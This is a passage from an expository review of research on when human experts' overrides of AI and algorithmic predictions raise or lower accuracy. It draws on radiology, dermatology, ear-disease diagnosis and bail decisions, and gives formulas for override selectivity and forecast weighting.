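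People's confidence in the model fell more than their confidence in themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. Part of the fall was reasonable, because participants had heard that the model was sophisticated and then saw it miss by about 23 percentiles on average in the student task. But their own forecasts missed by about 27, so the model's errors were not a good reason to prefer their own judgment. The difference in the table is smaller when the human forecaster was someone else, so some of the tolerance may apply only to one's own errors.

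In these studies, people moved away from the model mainly because they lost confidence in it, and their confidence in the human did not explain the change. Another of the studies did raise people's confidence in their own forecasts. All 206 participants saw both sets of forecasts, but the rule for earning money varied. Those paid for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth rated their confidence in their own forecasts at 3.20, compared with 2.67 for those under stricter rules, although the easier target did not improve their performance relative to the model. They rated the model about the same as the others did but chose it less often, though one of the two comparisons fell just short of statistical significance.

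### Radiologists and the same X-ray

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. For each condition, the radiologists gave a probability that it was present and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. They sometimes saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI used only the X-ray. Before starting, the radiologists saw figures on its accuracy and 50 example predictions.

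Agarwal and colleagues scored the AI and the radiologists against the average opinion of five chest specialists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, was 0.85. Optimally combining its predictions with the radiologists' would have raised the AUC to 0.88.

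Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' probability estimates 18.3% closer to the AI's, but did not make them significantly more accurate on average. The clinical history reduced their error by 4%, so they did have useful information that the AI lacked. The AI's predictions made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and when the radiologist was unsure, but less accurate when the AI was uncertain and when the radiologist was already confident that nothing was wrong.

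To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists revised their beliefs:

log-odds after seeing the AI = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × (log-odds from the radiologist's own reading).

An ideal judge gives full weight to the AI's evidence (*b* = 1) and to her own (*d* = 1), provided that the AI's evidence includes only what it adds to her own reading. Agarwal and colleagues define automation neglect as *b* being smaller than *d*, so that the radiologist gives the AI too little weight relative to herself. In their best-fitting model, radiologists make this error and also show signal dependence neglect, treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own although both come partly from the same X-ray.

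A radiologist whose only error is giving the AI too little weight still moves her estimate in the right direction, so any change she makes to a decision improves it. Counting the same evidence twice can make her decisions worse. Suppose 20% of patients have a condition, and a faint shadow on the X-ray triples the odds, from 1:4 to 3:4. A radiologist who notices the shadow puts the probability at 43%. The AI's prediction reflects the same shadow, so it should not change her mind. If she treats it as new evidence, she triples the odds again and reaches 69%. Even if she gives it half weight (*b* = 0.5), she reaches 57% and may order treatment that she had rightly decided against.

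The radiologists therefore gave the AI too little weight in general, but still changed some answers they should have kept. The estimate of *d* was close to 1, so they gave their own readings roughly the right weight. In that sense, they undervalued the AI more than they overvalued themselves. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or misunderstood what the AI could do.

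Kovach and colleagues' photograph experiment is a reason to be careful with this explanation. This kind of model predicted people's updates less well than two alternatives, because it implies small changes when people are nearly certain, and the participants made large ones. But they were laypeople who saw a verbal recommendation, while the radiologists saw probabilities. The main result, that the AI's predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, doesn't depend on this model of updating.

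### When experience earns confidence

Experts are sometimes right to trust their own judgment. In a 2009 article, Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied the intuitions of firefighters and other professionals, agreed that this requires two conditions. The available cues must reliably predict what happens, and the expert must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Without these conditions, they argue, even strong confidence is not good evidence that a judgment is correct.

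Experts in many professions get poor feedback on their judgments. An anaesthetist learns within minutes whether a dose was too high, but a radiologist may never learn whether a shadow was pneumonia. Agarwal and colleagues note that only imaging, surgery or an autopsy can confirm an enlarged heart, and that even where definitive tests exist, whether doctors run them depends on the radiologist's recommendation. An employer never sees how a rejected applicant would have performed.

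Other professions work in settings that are not very regular. In Dietvorst and colleagues' student task, the model's forecasts correlated with the students' actual success at only 0.53, and the participants' forecasts at 0.16. Practice can't teach someone to predict what the available facts don't reveal, but it can still make them feel more skilled, especially if they mostly remember the cases that went well.

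Even an expert who gets excellent feedback on her own cases can't tell how she compares with the model unless she sees both her answers and the model's on the same cases, along with the outcomes. Dietvorst and colleagues gave participants this information, but for only 10 or 15 cases, and most still didn't draw the right conclusion.

### Using AI for reassurance

Partridge, Gillespie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, interviewed 30 clinicians who look for melanoma, 25 of whom had used AI tools. Experienced clinicians usually decided first and then consulted the AI as a "checker" or "validator". "I quite like it when AI agrees with me," said a melanographer, a technician who photographs skin. One dermatologist said they would remove a lesion they still found suspicious even if the AI classed it as benign.

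The clinicians had some good reasons to put their own judgment first. They can feel a lesion, ask whether it itches and compare it with the patient's other moles, while the AI usually has only an image. Deciding before they see the AI's answer also keeps their judgment independent. But a clinician who values the AI for agreeing with her may not gain much from it, since it can correct her only when they disagree. Agreement can also make her overconfident if the same feature has misled them both.

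*Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS* found similar attitudes among cardiologists. Drogt, Jongsma and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 of them about an algorithm designed to rule out coronary artery disease, and 8 valued it partly for clarifying or verifying the doctor's own analysis. Two said that doctors should be able to overrule it on the basis of intuition. These interviews did not measure how often clinicians overrode an AI or how often those overrides were right. The cardiologists were discussing a system they expected to use. Partridge and colleagues recruited their participants through professional contacts and referrals.

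### Liability, professional identity and different aims

An expert may override a model without thinking that she is more accurate, possibly because she would rather be blamed for her own mistake than for the model's. Ten of the 11 cardiologists told Drogt and colleagues that the clinician should remain fully responsible for a decision made with the algorithm.

Liability can't be the whole explanation, because the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment gave the AI too little weight even though they knew they were assessing past patients, whom their mistakes couldn't harm. A bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. The radiologists may have carried over habits from practice, but the students and online participants in the forecasting experiments had no such habits.

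Blame does affect decisions outside the laboratory, and a recommendation can change who bears it. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. For marginal cases, lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 40%. Albright argues that this fits with judges using a lenient recommendation to share the blame if a released defendant commits a violent crime. That mistake is public, whereas nobody sees that a detained defendant would have caused no trouble. Before the recommendations, some judges may have been strict because they feared blame, not because they were overconfident about predicting crime.

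Professional identity is another possible reason. Some of the clinicians in Partridge and colleagues' study saw relying on AI as "an excuse for not becoming an expert yourself", and others worried about losing their skills or being told what to do. A clinician with these concerns might keep her own answer even if she suspected that the AI was right. Identity may add to the preference for one's own judgment, but it isn't necessary, since Logg and colleagues' participants also favored themselves when guessing airline rankings, where they had no professional reputation to protect.

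An expert may also have different aims, like the dermatologist who removes a mole she thinks is probably benign. Four of the 11 cardiologists said a patient's wishes could justify extra tests, such as a scan to calm the patient's fears. But different aims can't explain the radiologists' automation neglect, because Agarwal and colleagues measured it in the probabilities the radiologists gave, not their treatment decisions.

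### Overconfident novices

If an inflated self-rating causes people to reject good advice, then novices who overrate themselves should reject it too. In a 2023 study, Gaole He, Lucie Kuiper and Ujwal Gadiraju found that people who overestimated their own performance on reasoning tasks tended to rely too little on an AI system. Andrew Caplin, David Deming and colleagues, who created the face-judging task that Kovach and colleagues adapted, found that among people of equal ability, AI assistance was more valuable to those who judged their own ability accurately. People who knew that their ability was low gained the most.

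Neither result required any professional training. Expertise probably matters because it changes how people rate themselves. In Partridge and colleagues' interviews, experienced melanographers said they used the AI to confirm decisions they had already made, while new colleagues used it as a guide. One recalled relying on it most when she started. Relying on it less is appropriate if a melanographer's accuracy has grown with her confidence. In Küper and colleagues' study, the more experienced dermatologists relied on the AI slightly less, although they were almost no more accurate than the others.

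Self-rating doesn't always predict how people use advice, though. In Logg and colleagues' weight-guessing experiment, people who were more confident in their first guess relied on the advice as much as the others did. Agarwal and colleagues report a later analysis of their radiologists in which neither personal characteristics nor accuracy without the AI predicted who would benefit from it. To find the doctors most likely to make harmful overrides, a hospital would have to compare each doctor's answers with the model's on the same patients, rather than rely on years of experience or a confidence survey.

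## When overrides lose more correct answers than they recover

If a hospital has a doctor's final decisions, the AI's outputs and the true diagnoses for the same patients, it can count how many correct answers the doctor's overrides lost and how many they recovered. Any difference in accuracy between the doctor with AI and the AI alone must come from these overrides, because the two give the same answer in every other case. Grove and Meehl's comparison of clinicians with formulas likewise depends only on the cases where the two disagree.

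### The count

Useful overrides add correct answers and harmful ones remove them. If there are more than two possible answers, an override can also swap one wrong answer for another, which leaves accuracy unchanged. So

accuracy of expert with AI − accuracy of AI alone = (useful overrides − harmful overrides) / all cases.

Suppose an AI is right on 900 of 1,000 scans and a doctor overrides it on 100 of them. If 40 of her overrides are useful, 50 are harmful and 10 swap one wrong answer for another, accuracy falls from 90% to 89%. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) express the change in accuracy as the override rate multiplied by the difference between the useful and harmful shares of overrides, here 10% × (40% − 50%), or −1 percentage point.

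With two possible answers, every override is either useful or harmful, so overrides raise accuracy only if they are right more than half the time. With more than two, they have to be right more often than the AI on the same cases. If a doctor overrides the AI 100 times, and she is right in 30 of those cases, the AI is right in 20 and neither is right in 50, accuracy goes up even though 70% of her overrides were wrong.

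The AI's overall accuracy doesn't appear in the formula, so a mediocre doctor can improve an excellent system if she rarely overrides it and is usually right when she does. The system's accuracy still matters because it determines how many mistakes she can find.

Two experts whose overrides have the same net result can also differ in how many correct answers they change to wrong ones. Ma and Zhang studied rules for overriding a language model's most common answer to competition mathematics problems. One rule produced 2.81 useful and 0.67 harmful overrides per 100 cases. A slightly stricter rule had a similar net gain, with 2.59 useful overrides and no harmful ones. Ma and Zhang recommend reporting both counts along with the override rate.

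### How selective an expert has to be

Suppose an expert makes her own judgment first, sees the AI's output and then either keeps her answer or adopts the AI's. She can override only where they disagree. With two possible answers, one of them is right in every disagreement. Let *g* be the rate at which she overrides when she is right and the AI is wrong, and *b* the rate at which she overrides when the AI is right and she is wrong. Her overrides raise accuracy if

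*g* × P(expert right, AI wrong) > *b* × P(AI right, expert wrong),

which is the same as

*g* / *b* > P(AI right, expert wrong) / P(expert right, AI wrong).

The ratio *g*/*b* measures her selectivity. A selectivity of 1 means that she overrides just as often when she is wrong as when she is right. If she is right on 80% of cases and her errors are independent of the AI's, she needs these values:

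| AI accuracy | AI right, expert wrong (per 1,000 cases) | Expert right, AI wrong (per 1,000 cases) | Selectivity needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 180 | 80 | 2.25 |
| 95% | 190 | 40 | 4.75 |
| 99% | 198 | 8 | 24.75 |

With the 99% accurate system, an expert who makes all 8 possible useful overrides still falls behind the AI if she also makes 9 harmful ones among the other 198 disagreements.

Now suppose this expert wrongly believes she is more accurate than a 90% system, so she overrides it every time they disagree. Her selectivity is 1. She recovers 80 answers and loses 180, so accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, the same as without the AI. If the hospital then buys a 99% system and she treats it the same way, she will still be right on 80% of cases, and her overconfidence will lower accuracy by 19 points instead of 10.

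People can lose most of the benefit of an accurate AI by rejecting only some of its predictions. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) describes a lie-detection experiment in which people who saw the predictions of a 90% accurate model were right 76% of the time.

An expert could do better by overriding only when she is sure enough. Suppose that on cases like this one her own judgment is right with probability *c*, and that the AI is right with probability *a* and errs independently. If they disagree, the probability that she is the one who is right is

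*c*(1 − *a*) / [*c*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *c*)*a*],

which is above one half only when *c* is greater than *a*. To override a 90% system, she needs to be right more than 90% of the time on cases like this one. This is where overestimation does its damage. If she feels 95% sure, she will think that she has a 68% chance of being right in the disagreement. If she is really right on only 85% of the cases where she feels that sure, the chance is 39%, and the override will probably be harmful.

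### Selectivity in seven clinical tasks

Researchers can calculate real clinicians' selectivity from records of their first answer, the AI's output, the final decision and the correct answer. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, collected such records from seven clinical tasks and counted every combination of right and wrong. They also proved a general version of the rule for two answers. If the AI is more accurate than the expert, and the expert departs from it only where their first judgments differ, then the expert with AI is more accurate than either alone exactly when more than half of the expert's overrides are right.

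The figures below are calculated from their counts. The last column also includes a few decisions in which the clinician first agreed with the AI and then changed her answer.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Selectivity needed | Selectivity achieved | Clinicians with AI, compared with AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding risk, colonoscopy video | 73% | 83% | 2.11 | 1.34 | −5.6 points |
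| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 2.08 | 1.45 | −3.6 |
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 1.27 | 1.08 | −3.0 |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 1.35 | 1.29 | −0.5 |
| Ulcerative colitis activity | 83% | 80% | 0.82 | 1.17 | +4.3 |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 0.72 | 2.74 | +7.3 |
| Spinal X-ray | 79% | 78% | 0.94 | 4.70 | +10.4 |

Clinicians with AI assistance beat the AI alone only on the three tasks where their unaided accuracy at least matched the AI's. A selectivity of 1.17 was enough for a gain on ulcerative colitis, but 1.45 led to a loss on heart traces, where the AI's larger advantage meant it was right in about two-thirds of disagreements. An expert who is fairly good at choosing when to override can still do harm if the system is much more accurate than she is.

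Campagner and colleagues describe the four losses as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages clinicians from correcting its mistakes. Their counts don't support that explanation very well. In those four tasks, clinicians who were right when the AI was wrong kept their answer 85–91% of the time, more often than in the ulcerative colitis task (78%) or the colorectal task (64%). They lost accuracy because they also kept 59–84% of their wrong answers when the AI was right, so most of their overrides rejected correct answers.

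The AI was simulated in all four tasks where overrides lost more correct answers than they recovered, and real in two of the other three. A simulated AI may make mistakes on cases where a real one wouldn't, so the comparison between tasks is less reliable. The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study, who also saw artificial errors, did worse than any of these groups. They kept their answer in 86% of the disagreements where they were right and 90% of those where the AI was right, a selectivity of 0.95 when they needed 2.43.

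### Estimates on a scale

Many expert judgments are numbers, such as a sales forecast, and an expert can move part of the way to the AI's figure. Suppose that neither the expert nor the AI is biased toward high or low estimates, and that their errors are uncorrelated. Let σ<sub>E</sub>² be the variance, or average squared size, of the expert's errors and σ<sub>A</sub>² the variance of the AI's. If the final estimate puts a weight *w* on the expert's figure and 1 − *w* on the AI's, its error variance is

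*w*²σ<sub>E</sub>² + (1 − *w*)²σ<sub>A</sub>².

The weight that makes this as small as possible is

*w*\* = σ<sub>A</sub>² / (σ<sub>E</sub>² + σ<sub>A</sub>²).

*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, traces such variance-minimising weights to a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger. Combining the two estimates beats using the AI alone when the combined variance is below the AI's variance, σ<sub>A</sub>². Expanding the square, cancelling σ<sub>A</sub>² from both sides and dividing by *w* leaves *w*(σ<sub>E</sub>² + σ<sub>A</sub>²) < 2σ<sub>A</sub>², or *w* < 2*w*\*. The combination therefore does worse than the AI alone when the expert's weight is more than twice the best weight, *w*\*.

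If the expert's error variance is 4 and the AI's is 1, the best weight on the expert is 0.2 and the break-even weight is 0.4:

| Weight on the expert | Weight on the AI | Error variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.60 |
| 1 | 0 | 4.00 |

Even this much weaker expert improves the estimate by 20% if she uses the right weight, but people tend to give their own estimates far more weight than that. In a forecasting experiment reported in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants gave an average weight of 0.41 to advice from a personal AI and 0.44 to advice from a human expert, leaving almost 0.6 for their own first estimates. Someone who gives her own estimate a weight of 0.59 beats the AI alone only if her typical error is less than about 1.5 times the AI's.

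Giving the expert and the AI equal weight is safer, but it beats the AI alone only if the expert's error variance is less than three times the AI's. *Unlocking the power of partnership* (2025) found a limit of this general kind in face recognition. Combining judgments with a person whose AUC was 0.855 could still improve on a machine whose AUC was 0.947, but for most people who were further behind, the combination did worse than the machine alone.

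The weight an expert gives the AI can vary from case to case, as it does in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022), where the ideal combination relies entirely on whichever of the human and the algorithm has the lower loss. People seem to vary the weight too little. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) cites work by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people relied too much on an algorithm when their own insight was more valuable, and too little when it was less valuable. An expert whose average weight is sensible can therefore still do worse than the AI on routine cases and miss the exceptions she should have caught.

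### When the expert and the AI make the same mistakes

The examples so far assume independent errors, which favors the expert. With independent errors, the 80% expert and the 90% system are both wrong on 2% of cases, and she needs a selectivity of 2.25. If they are both wrong on 5% of cases (an error correlation of 0.25), she needs a selectivity of 3, and if they are both wrong on 8% (a correlation of 0.5), she needs 6. If the AI errs only where she also errs, none of her overrides can recover a correct answer.

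The same thing happens with numerical estimates. If the errors have correlation ρ, the best weight on the expert becomes

*w*\* = (σ<sub>A</sub>² − ρσ<sub>E</sub>σ<sub>A</sub>) / (σ<sub>E</sub>² + σ<sub>A</sub>² − 2ρσ<sub>E</sub>σ<sub>A</sub>),

and the break-even weight is still twice the best one. With variances of 4 and 1, a correlation of 0.25 cuts the best weight from 0.2 to 0.125. At 0.5 it reaches zero, and the expert's estimate adds nothing to the AI's. *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (2011) sets out the condition under which combining two unbiased forecasts with correlated errors is an improvement.

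People and AI systems often make the same errors. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) compared people's forecasts with those of large language models and found that their errors were positively correlated. Asking the models to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but didn't reliably remove it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports that people's errors were more similar to the model's when they had its assistance.

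A second expert's opinion doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If both experts and the machine made independent errors, a second expert who was 80% accurate would agree with the first expert four times as often when the first was right as when she was wrong. That selectivity of 4 would be enough to beat a 90% accurate system. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) tested a procedure in which a second person breaks the tie when the first disagrees with the machine. The procedure was consistently less accurate than the machine alone, even where the machine was only slightly better than a single person. In five of the domains, people's judgments correlated more closely with each other than with the machine's, so the second person would often have repeated the first one's mistake.

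*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models an expert and an AI that each average a set of clues, some of which they share. In this model, a perfectly rational expert never does worse by seeing the AI's estimate, because she can allow for the overlap. An expert who treats the AI's estimate as independent counts the shared clues twice, and beyond a certain level of AI accuracy, she does worse than the AI alone. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that radiologists double-count in this way.

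The overlap between the AI's clues and the expert's strongly affects how precise the AI must be to do better alone than she does with its help. Suppose the expert's clues tell her as much as she knew about such cases beforehand. If she already has 20% of the AI's clues, the AI alone does better once its evidence is about 3.1 times as precise as hers, where precision is one divided by the error variance. At 45% overlap the threshold is about 1.5 times, and at 67% it is 1.1. Above 75%, the AI alone does better as soon as it is more precise than she is. Amin and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently good AI will always overtake the expert who uses it, unless people learn to use it better. They assume the expert knows exactly how accurate she and the AI are, and leave overconfidence for future work. An overconfident expert would put even more weight on her own clues, so the AI would probably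 overtake her at a lower level of precision.

Byun and Wilder drop the assumption that the expert knows how good the AI is, and suppose she knows only that its estimates are related to the truth to at least some minimum degree. If its errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with hers, she can always guarantee an improvement on her own estimate by giving the AI's estimate a small weight. If the errors are positively correlated, she can get that guarantee only if her own judgment is weak enough, or the AI's minimum quality high enough, to outweigh the overlap. These guarantees compare the expert with AI to the expert alone, so they don't establish whether she should override a system known to be better. They do show that an expert who discounts an AI of unknown quality may simply be cautious, but she no longer has that excuse once someone has measured the AI's accuracy on her cases.

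Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, argue that a team that combines two answers using each side's confidence can beat its better member only if the correlation between the two sides' errors is below a critical value. When both sides are equally accurate and close to chance, this value is about equal to their accuracy. Among 4,000 pairings of a person with an image-labelling model, those below the critical value gained 4.2 points on average, and those above it gained almost nothing.

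The closed-form threshold is an approximation that holds only for judges who are barely better than chance, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. For equally accurate judges, the formula gives a critical correlation above 1, which is impossible, once their accuracy passes about 62%. At 80% accuracy, it gives 3.2. The paper's own examples, including one with two radiologists who are right 75% of the time, apply the formula well outside the range where it holds. A hospital shouldn't use it to decide whether its doctors can improve on an AI.

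Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) conclude in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that essentially any fixed rule for combining human and AI predictions, such as averaging their probabilities or following whoever is more confident, must do worse than both in some settings if it beats both in others. They suggest this might be avoided by letting one side correct only the other's "obvious" errors, meaning errors it is certain about, which is close to Meehl's broken-leg case.

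### When one kind of error costs more

Comparing the number of correct answers lost and recovered gives a missed cancer and an unnecessary biopsy equal weight. If a missed disease is *k* times as bad as a false alarm, the accuracy an override needs depends on its direction. When the AI's output is "healthy" and the doctor diagnoses disease, her overrides do more good than harm if they are right more than 1/(*k* + 1) of the time. When the AI's output is "disease" and she judges the patient healthy, they need to be right more than *k*/(*k* + 1) of the time.

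With *k* = 9, a miss counts as much as nine false alarms, so adding a diagnosis helps patients on balance if the doctor is right more than 10% of the time, and removing one helps if she is right more than 90% of the time. Suppose a doctor adds a diagnosis 100 times and is right on 20. She loses 60 correct answers on net, but she avoids 20 misses and causes 80 false alarms, a net benefit equal to avoiding 100 false alarms. Suppose she also removes a diagnosis 100 times and is right on 80. She gains 60 correct answers on net, but she avoids 80 false alarms and causes 20 misses, a net harm equal to 100 false alarms. A hospital that judged overrides by accuracy alone would stop the additions, which help patients, and encourage the removals, which harm them.

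Byun and Wilder apply the same logic to a researcher deciding whether to fund an experiment, who should go ahead if the chance of success is at least the cost divided by the payoff. For numerical estimates, a 2004 paper by Elliott and Timmermann, described in *Forecast combinations*, showed that the best weights depend strongly on how much worse it is to err in one direction than in the other. The weights of 0.2 and 0.4 in the earlier example are right only if overestimates and underestimates of the same size are equally bad.

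### Professors and residents diagnosing ear disease

Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) published enough detail in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* to do most of this count for three levels of expertise. Three professors of otology (ear medicine), five senior residents and five junior residents classified 100 endoscope images of eardrums as chronic otitis media, otitis media with effusion (fluid behind the eardrum) or neither. Three months later, they classified the same images in a new order, this time seeing the AI's answer but no explanation or confidence score.

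The AI was right on 95 images, which makes 285 of the professors' 300 readings. With the AI, the professors were right on 269 (89.7%), so they made 16 more harmful overrides than useful ones. Yi and colleagues report 11 readings in which a professor first disagreed with the AI, didn't adopt its answer, and was right. These were the only useful overrides, because a professor who first agreed with a wrong AI would have had to change to the right answer, and all 48 of the professors' changes from wrong to right came from adopting the AI's answer. The professors therefore made 27 harmful overrides (11 + 16).

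The same steps give a narrow range for the residents:

| | Professors | Senior residents | Junior residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings | 300 | 500 | 500 |
| Right without AI | 236 (78.7%) | 325 (65.0%) | 272 (54.4%) |
| AI alone right | 285 (95.0%) | 475 (95.0%) | 475 (95.0%) |
| Right with AI | 269 (89.7%) | 469 (93.8%) | 433 (86.6%) |
| Useful overrides | 11 | 14–17 | 8–10 |
| Harmful overrides | 27 | 20–23 | 50–52 |
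| Net loss compared with AI alone | 16 (5.3 points) | 6 (1.2 points) | 42 (8.4 points) |

All three groups were far more accurate with the AI than without it, but less accurate than the AI alone. The professors were the best at catching its mistakes. They corrected 11 of the 15 AI errors they encountered, compared with at most 17 of 25 for the senior residents and 10 of 25 for the junior residents. But they also overrode 27 of the 285 correct outputs. To match the AI's accuracy, they would have had to override no more than 11 of those, or about 4%.

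The junior residents, the least expert group, lost the most, so harmful overrides are not limited to experts. They adopted the AI's answer in 80% of cases where their first diagnosis differed from it, compared with 66% for the professors, but when they didn't adopt it, they were right only 17% of the time. The senior residents did best, possibly because they knew enough to catch some errors and still deferred in 84% of such cases.

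Yi and colleagues also published a count of "rejected" recommendations, in which the professors were right 11 of 26 times, or 42%. This count makes their overrides look better than they were because it covers only readings in which the professor's diagnosis three months earlier had differed from the AI's. It includes at most 15 of the 27 harmful overrides. In the other 12 or more, the professor had originally given the same correct answer as the AI, then chose a different one after seeing the AI's.

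Yi and colleagues attribute such changes to the professors reading the same image differently on different days. That is plausible, and it means much of the loss may have little to do with professors defending an opinion they already held. These readings still count as overrides because the professor had the right answer on the screen and gave a different one.

Every clinician read the images first without the AI and then with it three months later, so any learning in between would be mixed up with the effect of the AI. This would not affect the comparison with the AI alone, which uses only the second reading. More seriously, there were only three professors, so one unusual reader could account for much of the difference between 11 and 27. Yi and colleagues' margins of error allow for a different choice of images but not for a different choice of doctors.

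The correct answers came from two experienced otologists who labelled every image, and the researchers dropped any image on which the two disagreed. This probably removed the hardest cases, where the AI may be weakest and a professor's judgment most valuable. The 100 images also included no completely normal ears, so the results may not carry over to an ordinary clinic.

### What an organisation has to record

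An organisation can find out whether its experts' overrides raise or lower accuracy if it records the AI's output as the expert saw it and the final decision, then establishes the correct answer for each case where the two differ. In the other cases, the AI's output and the final decision are either both right or both wrong, so they don't need checking. This takes much less work than a full audit. To find out how many of the AI's mistakes its experts let through, the organisation also needs to check some of the cases where they accepted the AI's output.

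If the expert records her own answer before she sees the AI's, the organisation can calculate her selectivity. It can also separate the cases where she stuck to her first answer from those where she abandoned an answer that the AI shared. The ear-disease study could do this only with readings three months apart. Recording a probability is more useful than a yes or no because it shows whether she overrides only when her confidence in her own answer exceeds the AI's accuracy. If she also briefly notes any information she used that the AI lacked, the organisation can count broken-leg cases separately. The direction of each override matters when one kind of error does more harm than the other.

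The correct answer for each case should come from something other than the expert's decision or the AI's output, such as a laboratory test or a later outcome. A hospital may never learn that answer if, for example, a doctor overrides the AI and sends a patient home without a test. The hospital would therefore have to test or follow up at least a random sample of such patients.

It also takes many overrides to tell whether they lose more correct answers than they recover. With two possible answers, the 95% margin of error on the share of overrides that are right is about 10 percentage points either way after 100 overrides and about 5 after 400. A doctor who overrides 20 times a month would need 20 months to reach 400, so a hospital will usually have a clear answer for a department long before it has one for any single doctor.

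The log should also record which version of the AI produced each output. If an update raises the system's accuracy from 90% to 95%, an 80% accurate expert with independent errors needs more than twice the selectivity to break even. Her successful overrides of the old version then don't show that she should override the new one.

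## What recorded overrides by judges, managers and forecasters did to accuracy

Counting useful and harmful overrides requires knowing the right answer for each case, which is often unavailable outside experiments. When a bail judge detains a defendant against an algorithm's advice, the judge never learns whether the defendant would have returned to court if released. Such records therefore include outcomes for only some cases, and the person being evaluated determines which ones.

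Mistaken detentions, unlike mistaken releases, do not become public, as with the bail judges Albright studied. A court that counted only the mistakes it could see would therefore favour overrides towards detention and conclude that its judges should detain more people.

### Filling in the missing outcomes

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) explain in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on algorithms in courts, that detained defendants may be riskier than released defendants with the same risk score, because the judge may have detained them for something the score leaves out, such as a gang tattoo. Assuming that the two groups would have behaved alike can therefore mislead.

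Courts often assign each case to whichever judge is on duty, so judges receive similar mixes of defendants, almost as if by lottery. Some judges are more lenient than others, and their cases can be used to estimate how many of the people detained by strict judges would have committed misconduct if released. Suppose one judge releases 80% of her defendants and 13% of those released commit misconduct, while another releases 90% and 14% of those released do. Extending the line through these two points suggests that the rate would be about 15% if a judge released everyone.

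Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used differences in leniency between judges in a 2018 study of bail decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk. In simulations, an algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7%, or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%. Ashesh Rambachan later analysed the same data with weaker assumptions and estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Neither study measured overrides, because the judges had not seen the algorithm's predictions.

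### Bail judges and the algorithm at the same release rate

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measured overrides in 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's algorithm added up points for facts such as age, earlier arrests and parole status to give each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for anyone with a 6 for new arrests, about 16% of cases, and release for everyone else.

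The judges usually made up their minds before the hearing, from a written report. It contained the scores, the recommendation and some facts that the algorithm didn't use, such as a detailed description of the charges, whether the defendant was homeless and any concerns a pretrial officer had noted. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

The law allowed these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. This largely rules out overrides made because a judge had a different aim. Judges could still differ in how much risk they accepted, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. A judge who agrees with the algorithm about who is risky but wants to release more people then has the same misconduct rate as the algorithm, and her overrides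 don't count against her.

When a judge and an algorithm release the same number of defendants, their misconduct rates differ only because of the defendants they disagree about. For example, each might release 85 of the same 100 defendants, with 75 in common. The judge then releases 10 people the algorithm would have detained, and detains 10 it would have released. If 3 of the judge's 10 commit misconduct and 1 of the algorithm's 10 would have, the judge's overrides add 2 cases of misconduct among 85 released defendants, or 2.4 percentage points.

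To compare judges with the algorithm, Angelova and colleagues had to estimate what the misconduct rate would be if everyone up to a given score were released, including the people judges had detained. They plotted each judge's release rate for that group against the misconduct rate of those she released, then extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. This gave an estimated misconduct rate of 13.8% for defendants the algorithm recommended releasing and 14.7% for all defendants. They repeated this for other score cut-offs so that they could compare each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate.

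The judges did worse than the algorithm on average, and by a wide enough margin that chance is an unlikely explanation:

| | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Extra misconduct under the judges, at the same release rate | 2.4 points | 0.5 |
| Judges who did worse than the algorithm | 90% | 6.1 |
| Judges who did worse than releasing people at random | 69% | 14.1 |
| *Share worse than the algorithm under other assumptions:* | | |
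| Lines extended only as far as the most lenient judge | at least 87% | 7.7 |
| Misconduct weighted by its cost to society | 91% | 6.1 |
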